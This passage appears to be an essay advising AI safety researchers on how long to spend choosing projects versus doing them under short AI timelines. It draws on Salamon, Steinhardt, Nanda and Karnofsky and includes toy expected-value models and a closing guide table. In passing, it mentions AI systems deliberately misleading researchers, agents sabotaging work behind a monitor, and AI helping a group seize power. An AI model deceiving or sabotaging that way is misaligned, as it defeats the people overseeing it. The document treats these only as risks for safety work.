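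People also have to be able to trust what the AI system produces. METR found faster progress on tasks with clear answers, but in the theory of agents, people disagree about what a good answer would look like. A system that excels at proving theorems could help a lot with a well-stated conjecture but much less with deciding which conjecture matters for safety. A misaligned system might also deliberately mislead researchers. This suggests that researchers who hope to hand their work over to AI should spend some of their time developing ways to check the results.

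One critic guessed that, even if all this holds, short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful, because researchers could spend that time on today's models or on policy, but gave no calculation for the figure. The critic also pointed out that theorists have an obvious motive to believe that their work will keep its value, so this could be another justification that people invent after choosing their projects.

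The argument also affects which parts of a project to do first. If AI is about to make programming much easier, a researcher might leave the parts that need a lot of code until later. But AI can't speed up everything. A reader gave the example of research on ageing, where scientists have to follow people for years. The data they collect now will be useful to any AI system that studies ageing later. Likewise, someone who wants to advise a senator in 2028 might start getting to know the senator's staff now, since an AI system can't do that part of the work.

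### What should an emergency change?

Many people who expect AI soon call the situation an emergency, and some put the rest of their lives on hold. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Anna Salamon says that whether this makes sense depends on how long the emergency will last and how well people know what to do about it.

Skipping sleep might help someone finish a task due in five hours, but a person who wants to get as much as possible done this year will do better if she sleeps tonight. Similarly, someone who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage knows what she needs, so she might reasonably work long hours at a job that leaves her too tired to think. If she didn't know what would save her home, she would need the energy to find out.

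Salamon thinks AI risk is more like this last case. She argues that people don't know what will make AI safe, so they should mostly build abilities useful in many situations, such as scientific knowledge, honesty and experience of finishing projects together. She says this depends more on how little people know than on how much time they have. In her view, many people who are exhausting themselves on a particular plan might contribute at least as much by building general abilities, even over five years.

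She wrote this in 2022, when she wouldn't have been surprised if the most dangerous period was a couple of years away or more than thirty. METR's assessment makes the longer end of that range less likely, and general abilities take time to become useful. But the assessment doesn't show which safety projects will work, so her main reason still holds. That reason applies less to people who already know what to do, for instance if an AI company has asked them for a specific test before its next release.

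An organiser who campaigns for a pause in AI development wants people to prepare for years of work. Some supporters get frustrated with protests, which start small and need a lot of cooperation, and would rather make a video that might go viral. The organiser thinks these supporters are mistaking panic for seriousness, which makes them jump from one short-lived project to another. The organiser's strategy takes about three to six years but is meant to bring some benefits along the way.

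A reader asked whether this meant giving up on the shortest timelines. The organiser replied that if nothing people could do would work within three years, they should stop wasting time on that scenario and do things that take longer. This is sensible, but it leaves open whether anything would work that quickly. Getting a company to adopt a monitoring method might take months, while building a mass movement probably takes years. The benefits a slow project produces along the way therefore matter a lot, since a protest movement that had persuaded nobody by 2028 would be a poor bet for anyone who takes METR's findings seriously.

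In *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, Sarah, who writes the newsletter Longer Ramblings, says she thinks people trying to reduce AI risk should work as though AI may arrive within a few years, but shouldn't live that way. She worries that she would care less about a friend's engagement if she were silently counting down to the end of the world. She also thinks people who believe they have very little time see every opportunity as one of the last, so they act on impulse and overlook options that would take longer to produce results.

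### Does urgency distort judgement?

In a comment on her own essay, Salamon says that people often make worse decisions when rushed, and that con artists take advantage of this. She adds that urgent messages can spread because they are urgent. If "this is an emergency, tell everyone" makes people pass a message on before thinking about it, that message will reach more people than a careful one, whether or not it is true. She is writing about life in general, but this would be a serious problem for people choosing safety projects. She recommends being wary of any claim that an emergency requires you to do some specific thing, much as you would be if a stranger asked you for money.

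*a simple argument for trying less hard* (2026) applies this to effort as well as speed. People who work on AI safety often can't tell whether they are making things better or worse. For example, safety research can also make AI more capable, and activism can turn people against the cause. The essay quotes Holden Karnofsky, a prominent figure in the field, who thinks his work is only slightly more than 50 percent likely to help. People in this position need good judgement above all. But the harder they push towards a goal, the more they are tempted to interpret the evidence in its favour, and the less time they have to question it. So, other things being equal, they should try less hard.

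Suppose a campaigner has worked 70-hour weeks for a year on a law that would require AI companies to test their models. A colleague shows her evidence that companies would simply design models to pass the tests. She might welcome the warning, but accepting it would mean admitting that the year was largely wasted. Someone who had given the campaign a few hours a week would have less to lose.

The claim that effort distorts judgement is plausible, but *a simple argument for trying less hard* offers little evidence for it. A footnote only calls it well known in psychology, and adds that the AI model Opus 4.8 wrote the sentence. The essay doesn't estimate the size of the effect, and allows that there may be stronger arguments for trying even harder. Someone who has spent ten unhurried years on a theory may be just as reluctant to give it up as the campaigner. One reader also pointed out that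 questioning your own plan is hard work, so the advice should be to push less hard in a direction you have already settled on.

Some people need the opposite advice. A reader of Salamon's essay thought that many people ask too little of themselves and, if they were more purposeful, could do useful work on AI risk without sacrificing the rest of their lives.

### Quick projects and quick choices

Short timelines favour projects that produce results soon, at least for people who can do something useful in the time available. Whether they also favour choosing a project quickly is a separate question, though people often go straight from "there isn't much time" to "I have to start something today".

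An engineer could spend three weeks asking people at AI companies which safety tools they lack, build one in two months, and still have something useful years before a student who immediately accepted her first PhD offer.

When timelines are short, choosing slowly uses up a larger share of the remaining time. Three weeks is about 1 percent of six years but about 6 percent of one year. A bad choice also matters more, because there is less time to recover from it. Someone with ten years could try a dozen ten-month projects and learn from the ones that failed, but someone with one year can finish only one. How long to spend choosing therefore depends on how much another week of looking would improve the choice.

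Short timelines can also make choosing easier by ruling out some options. MacAskill and Taylor point out that reaching out to high-school students is much less valuable if AI research will be fully automated by 2027 than if that takes until 2035. The same goes for supporting candidates for junior political office, who may need years to reach a more influential one. By contrast, detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques look best on short timelines. Someone who is mainly worried about the next two years can quickly rule out the slow options and spend the rest of her time comparing the others carefully.

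Some choices can't wait. If a government is taking comments on a draft AI law until Friday, a lawyer who wants to influence it has to decide this week. She can name the deadline and what she would lose by missing it. But if her only reason for deciding today is that superintelligence might arrive in 2028, she probably has time to call two people who have tried something similar and decide next week.

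## How should time be divided between choosing a project and doing it?

Suppose a newcomer has 12 weeks and a long list of projects that all look equally good to her. One in ten is worth 10 points per week of work, and the others are worth 1. She can spend a week checking a project to find out which kind it is, for instance by talking to the people who would have to use the result.

If she starts a project at random, she can expect 1.9 points a week, or 22.8 over the 12 weeks. If she checks five first, she has only seven weeks left for the work, but she has a 41 percent chance of finding at least one good project. She can therefore expect about 4.7 points a week from the best of the five, or 32.8 in total. Five is the best number of checks, though four is nearly as good. With 50 weeks, the best number is about 14, which gives her an expected 286 points, compared with 95 for starting at random.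 So someone with more time should check more projects but spend a smaller share of her time checking (28 percent here, instead of 42).

Other assumptions give different results, and checking first can turn out to be a mistake.

| Over 12 weeks | Start at random | Check five, then do the best |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 22.8 | 32.8 |
| Checking tells her nothing | 22.8 | 13.3 |
| Good projects are worth 2 points a week instead of 10 | 13.2 | 9.9 |
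| Each check takes a working day instead of a week | 22.8 | 51.5 |

Five weeks of checking is worthwhile only if good projects are at least four times as valuable as the others. AI safety projects probably differ by more than that, but it is more doubtful that a newcomer can tell them apart with a week of checking. If she can't predict which work will matter, she loses more than 40 percent of what she could have done in exchange for those five weeks. But if she can get the same answer in a day, she loses very little by choosing carefully.

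### What the model leaves out

People get better at research by doing it. If each week of work makes the newcomer 10 percent more productive, she gets 40.6 points by starting at random and 44.5 by checking first, so checking is only slightly better. A complete beginner may well improve faster than that at first.

She can also stop checking as soon as she finds a good project, instead of checking all five, which raises her total from 32.8 to 41.8.

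The biggest omission is that she can switch projects. Suppose she learned as much from a week of working on a project as from a week of checking it. Then she should start a project on the first day, drop it after a week if it turns out to be worth only 1, and try another. She can expect 61.9 points this way, almost twice as many as by checking five projects first. If she needs the first week of every new project to set it up, the total falls to 48.6, which is still more than she can expect by checking five first.

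But switching helps only if a programmer can tell from the work that she should switch. She will find out within a week whether her tool runs, but she may never find out whether it makes a catastrophe less likely. If she doesn't, she will stay on a poor project and do no better than if she had picked one at random and stuck with it. She can therefore leave a question like "can I build this?" until after she has started, but she should ask "would anyone use it?" beforehand, because she won't find out by building it.

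Some projects are worth nothing until somebody finishes them. If such a project takes ten weeks, a researcher who has twelve can spend at most two weeks deciding whether to do it.

### Cheap tests

A project usually has several parts that all have to succeed, and people tend to begin with the easiest. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt writes in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018) that he used to finish the easy parts, discover that the hard part was impossible, and have to throw everything away. He now begins with the tasks from which he expects to learn the most per hour about whether the project can work. He had made little progress for over a year before the change, and afterwards finished a project about every four months, though he says other changes helped too.

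Suppose a researcher wants to build a tool that helps AI companies detect deceptive models. She needs a dataset, which will take her 12 days and has a 90 percent chance of working out. She also needs a company that would use the tool. Finding out will take her two days, and there is a 65 percent chance that the answer is yes. (The proportions come from one of Steinhardt's examples.)

If she starts with the dataset and it fails, she saves the two days of calls. There is a 10 percent chance of that, so she saves 0.2 days on average. If she starts with the calls and every company says no, she saves the 12 days of work on the dataset. There is a 35 percent chance of that, so she saves 4.2 days on average.

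This calculation assumes that she learns whether a task has failed only at the end. If a failure could show up at any moment, she can compare the tasks' daily failure rates instead. For a task that takes *T* days and succeeds with probability *p*, the rate is −ln(*p*)/*T*. The rate is 0.009 for the dataset and 0.215 for the calls, so the calls still come first.

The two methods sometimes disagree, as they do for a 30-minute task with a 90 percent chance of success and a four-hour task with a 40 percent chance. The first method favors the short task, since doing it first saves 24 minutes on average and doing the long one first saves 18. The second narrowly favors the long task, because a task that is likely to fail will probably do so early. Steinhardt admits that people can't estimate such numbers well, and he sorts his own chances of success into rough groups. A researcher who gets opposite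 answers from two reasonable methods can pick either task and start.

She can save more time by testing a part without finishing it. For example, she could collect a small sample of the data and read some of it before building the whole dataset. Steinhardt recommends testing every part this way, as far as possible, before completing any of them.

He also likes to find out how well a method could do at best by "cheating" on one part of it. For example, suppose someone wants to build a monitor that warns human supervisors when an AI agent sabotages its work. She can first play the monitor herself in a staged test where she already knows which actions are sabotage. If the supervisors ignore even her perfect warnings, a better monitor won't help. She can also try the simplest existing method to see how much room it leaves for improvement, a comparison the field put off for a long time with sparse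 autoencoders.

One failed test may be only weak evidence against an approach. Steinhardt says that someone who tries an approach once and gets nowhere has perhaps tried 0.1 percent of the ways to carry it out. He therefore asks why it failed, and whether other versions would fail for the same reason. He once spent months on several approaches before noticing a flaw they all shared, which he could have noticed after two weeks. When he feels pessimistic about an idea, he tries to show that it can't work, and if he can't, he often becomes more optimistic about it.

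Miranda (2026), who teaches research skills at Stanford, similarly advises researchers to find the biggest uncertainty in a project and reduce it first. Speed won't fix a project that is going in the wrong direction, but projects can also fail because people move too slowly, even when the direction is right.

A researcher can use Steinhardt's method to learn quickly whether a project can succeed, but she could still end up efficiently finishing a project that doesn't matter. To avoid this, she can treat "success would reduce the risk" as one more part of the project that might fail, and test as much of it as she can.

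### When to stop or switch

Neel Nanda thinks that choosing and doing are different states of mind and that people should keep them separate. In *My Research Process*, he suggests stopping at least once a day, and for longer once a week, to ask whether you are working on the most important thing. In between, he suggests working without worrying about whether the plan is the best one. He writes down one goal each for the whole project, the next few weeks and the next few days, so that he can check against them. He usually spends no more than a few hours on a plan and expects to depart from it.

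His *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025) turns this into a schedule for newcomers. They should spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, they should work in sprints of one or two weeks, switching projects at the end of each sprint unless the current one looks really promising.

That default makes sense if most projects are poor, as in the model, and people tend to hang on to them, but it makes less sense for someone whose project passed several hard tests before she began. Someone who has dropped five projects in five weeks should probably finish the sixth because, as Nanda warns, people who keep switching before they have explored anything properly won't learn much.

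It's easier to stop a failing project if the researcher has set a date to review it. Without one, she has to notice by herself that the project is going badly, when she would much rather fix the next bug. A mentor can also help, since he hasn't spent three weeks on her code and will find it easier to tell her to drop the project.

A newcomer asked Nanda whether to spend hours, days or weeks choosing a research area before learning the skills for it. He replied that the best way to explore the options is often to try one. People who apply to work with him often spend a weekend on a small interpretability project, and he expects them to learn more from it about whether the work suits them than they would from a lot of reading. But he added that trying things is less helpful for someone who mainly wants to think about theories of change. A newcomer can learn from a weekend project whether she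 enjoys interpretability and is any good at it, but not whether it will help prevent a catastrophe.

### Projects that can do harm

The worst outcome considered so far is a wasted project. Some projects can also make things worse, and the harm from choosing one may outweigh the time spent on it.

In an exchange about which AI projects deserve funding, one person worried about campaigns to slow down AI by people who reach a large audience but know little about the subject. If their demands are vague or unenforceable, they may create opposition that hurts later, better campaigns. The person was replying to the idea that if things are going badly anyway, most attempts to change them should help. They thought experts were making good progress on specific, verifiable safety standards, and that this progress could be lost.

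Research can also backfire. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic gives several examples in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. A promising alignment method might draw people away from another that would have worked, make a company confident enough to release a dangerous model, or help a small group use AI to seize power. Even someone doing excellent safety work might do harm by annoying the wrong person.

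An interviewer asked Karnofsky whether someone could be 60 percent confident that a project would help, or whether it was more like 51 to 49. The interviewer counted projects that made no difference along with the harmful ones. Karnofsky answered that it was "worse than 51/49", and that the more people learn, the closer to 50 percent they will get. He was talking about effects on the whole future, over billions of years. For more limited aims, he thought 60 to 40 could be reasonable. People have quoted him, not quite accurately, as saying that there is a 49 percent chance that his actions are making things worse.

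If he is right, a small improvement in judgement matters a lot. Suppose a project does either one unit of good or one unit of harm. With a 51 percent chance of good, it does 0.02 units of good on average. With a 55 percent chance, it does 0.10, five times as much, so a researcher could reasonably spend half her time getting that improvement. However, Karnofsky doubts that more thinking gets people from 51 to 55 percent, because every time he returns to a project he finds new reasons for and against it. He is still excited to work on AI safety, and he advises people who can't tell which of several options will do the most good to choose the one that suits them.

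He is more confident about the field as a whole than about any one person in it. If 10,000 people each had an independent 51 percent chance of helping, there would be about a 98 percent chance that more of them helped than did harm. But people who read the same essays and copy each other's plans don't make independent mistakes, so widespread deference weakens this argument.

Jesse Clifton, who was executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The center tries to prevent AI from causing suffering on an enormous scale, and for six years he had thought this was the most important work in the world. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), he explains that he became increasingly convinced that nobody can tell whether such work reduces suffering or increases it. He stepped down in January 2025, according to the center, and took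 a part-time job directing grants for animal welfare, though he wasn't sure whether his doubts applied there too.

The other researchers on the organisation's conceptual team had reached a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Clifton's successors said they took the arguments seriously and would carry on. All of these people had access to the same arguments and plenty of time to discuss them. Clifton thought about the question for about a year and changed his career as a result, but he did not learn which projects help. Someone who plans to think until they are sure their work is good may therefore never start.

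Someone replying in the exchange about funding pointed out that waiting also has a downside. They asked how much later any better campaigns would come, and thought the effective altruism movement was reacting far too slowly for an emergency.

How much delay is worth accepting depends on how quickly the opportunity fades. Suppose an organiser is considering a campaign with a 60 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Launching it now is worth 2 units on average. She could first spend a month asking experienced policy people, who would talk her out of three quarters of harmful campaigns but also a quarter of good ones. Asking first is worth 2.6 units on average if the delay reduces the possible benefit by a fifth, but only 1.25 if it reduces the benefit by half. She should ask first if the delay would remove less than a third of the benefit,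 and launch now if it would remove more.

She can often get much of that advice without a month's delay. She could show her leaflet to three former parliamentary staff this week and change whatever they react badly to, or try the campaign in one town. This works as long as the first step is small enough to undo. A researcher who drops a failing project still can't unpublish a method that makes AI models more capable, and a politician who has decided that AI safety people are cranks may not take their next call.

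People sometimes try to avoid the choice by keeping options open, for instance by giving a government powers over AI that it can use later if needed. Karnofsky doesn't think this is neutral, because nobody knows who will hold those powers by then or how they will use them.

### Thinking for too long

Thinking about which project to choose can also do harm. It left one researcher mentioned earlier stressed and demotivated, and a course designer who wants newcomers to think more about strategy accepted that this is a real drawback. If a month of worry halves a researcher's output for the rest of the year, she would need to find a project twice as good to achieve as much in that time as she would have without the worry.

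The newcomer who asked Nanda about choosing a research area recognised a different problem. They would read an article recommending some other kind of work, wonder whether to do that instead, and then find another article that disagreed. They got less done and learned less than if they had just tried something. Nanda says this trap is common among the kind of people who want to get into AI safety. In the model, this newcomer is spending weeks on checks that give them no useful information.

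Someone who only reads may also fall behind her friends who do projects in her ability to choose one. A friend who has done six small projects in three months can often see that a proposed project is hopeless. Someone who spent those months reading can describe ten research agendas but may not know which she could carry out. They would both benefit from talking to each other, since the friend may not know which agendas would matter.

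Nanda points out that some people get stuck on a bad project and need to learn to leave, while others never start because they are waiting for the perfect one. General advice to slow down or speed up will therefore reach many people who need the opposite. They can judge which advice they need by looking at what they have done so far. Someone who has read about AI safety for six months without producing even a failed experiment should start something this week. If they have finished four projects and can't say who used any of them, they should stop and find out.

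A deadline for the decision helps with both problems. It also helps to ask what another week of thinking could change. If the researcher can name a fact that would change her choice, and a way to learn it, she should look into it before deciding. Otherwise, she has probably spent enough time choosing.

### What changes when AI agents do the work?

AI agents can now carry out much of a project, especially the programming, with little supervision. In the simple model, this doesn't change how much time people should spend choosing. If agents make every week of work ten times as productive, starting on a random project gives the newcomer 228 points and checking five first gives her 328. Five is still the best number to check, because a bad choice and a week of delay each lose her ten times as many points as before.

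The balance changes when agents speed up some parts of the work and not others. Suppose they can finish a project every week, but the newcomer needs two weeks to check each result. After 12 weeks she has 12 results and has checked six at most. Starting more projects would only add unchecked results. Her progress is now limited by her time for checking, so she should decide which results are worth checking before she asks for them.

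Something like this may be happening in science. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They mostly put the time back into research, and many said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. They also reported a shift towards safer questions and a lot of time spent verifying what AI produced.

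These are the scientists' own estimates, from a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, and presumably few of the scientists worked on AI safety. A longer list of untested ideas isn't necessarily bad, since a researcher with more ideas can pick better ones. The shift towards safer questions is more worrying, because it looks like streetlighting. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and funders of science. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that discovery still depends on tasks that AI may not be very good at yet.

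Candidate solutions are easier to check in some fields than in others. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and the search for better computer programs. In mathematics, a computer can often check a candidate with almost no effort, so researchers have made progress on problems open for decades by generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

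A researcher who needs a proof for one step of a safety case can set agents to work on twenty approaches at once and keep whichever one passes the checker, so she doesn't need to think hard about which to try first. She can't do the same with twenty plans for getting companies to accept safety rules, because each plan uses up the patience of the same few managers and officials. Agents could also make campaigns by people who know little about the field worse, by letting one enthusiast send a personalised letter to every member of parliament before anyone has told her that the proposal makes no sense.

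Other people's attention is already running short. arXiv, where researchers in many fields post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced that from October each person could submit only two papers a month. AI has removed the practical limit on how fast anyone can write papers, so arXiv introduced the cap as a temporary measure while it works out what to do.

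The cap is easy to get around because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. An astronomy blogger, telescoper (2026), expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the pace of science depend on volunteer moderators' time. With AI tools, a researcher can get from a question to a result in days, and people still choose the questions and judge the results. The complaint is fair from a researcher who chooses and judges carefully, but neither moderators nor readers can easily tell her papers from those of someone who doesn't.

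Few AI safety researchers write more than two papers a month, so the cap won't affect many of them. But they compete for the attention of a few busy people at AI companies and in government, who can't read twice as much because researchers now write twice as fast. A researcher will probably have more influence by sending them one result she has checked thoroughly than ten she hasn't.

Could AI also choose the projects? Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate research ideas that AI models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The 6,749 respondents worked in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. When other AI models judged the same ideas, they agreed only weakly with the scientists. A model that Evans trained on the scientists' ratings matched their judgments up to 27 percent better than the best of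 the other models, and was about as consistent with the experts as human peer reviewers are.

So AI can learn which ideas experts like. But the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. A similar model trained on the opinions of AI safety researchers might mostly recommend what the field already does, and a newcomer who followed it would be deferring to the field as a whole. The model would be more useful to her for finding objections. She could ask it for the five best reasons why her project won't help, then spend a day checking the two that worry her most.

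*You Can't Skip Exploration* says that research output depends on how many experiments people run, how much they learn from each one, and how well they choose them. Agents mostly help with the number of experiments. They also make many feasibility tests so quick that there is no point in debating feasibility first. If an agent can build a rough version of a tool by tomorrow, the researcher should ask for it today and use the time she saves to find out whether anyone wants it.

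### A short guide

The times in this table are rough judgements, not findings. They are for someone who already has a problem in mind and some account of how the project would help with it. Someone who thinks there is very little time left should shorten them, but not to zero.

| Situation | Before starting | After starting |
|---|---|---|
| A first project, which you can drop at any time | An afternoon to two days | Decide after one or two weeks; switch unless it looks promising |
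| A project of about three months | One or two weeks, mostly on testing the link most likely to fail | Set a date each month for deciding whether to stop, and write down in advance what would make you stop |
| Founding an organisation or changing career | One to three months, including a small trial of the real work and talks with people who think it is a bad idea | Put off hiring and long commitments until the trial has worked |
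| A campaign, a publication or anything else that could do lasting harm | Ask people who know the area, even if the deadline is close | Begin with a version small enough to take back |
| An opportunity that ends on Friday | Make two phone calls and decide by Thursday | Review the decision the week after |
| Something an AI agent can build in a day | Just try it | Check the result before you show it to anyone whose attention you will need again |
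| You can't name anything that would change your mind | Stop choosing and take the project that suits you best | Work on it without reopening the question until the next planned review |
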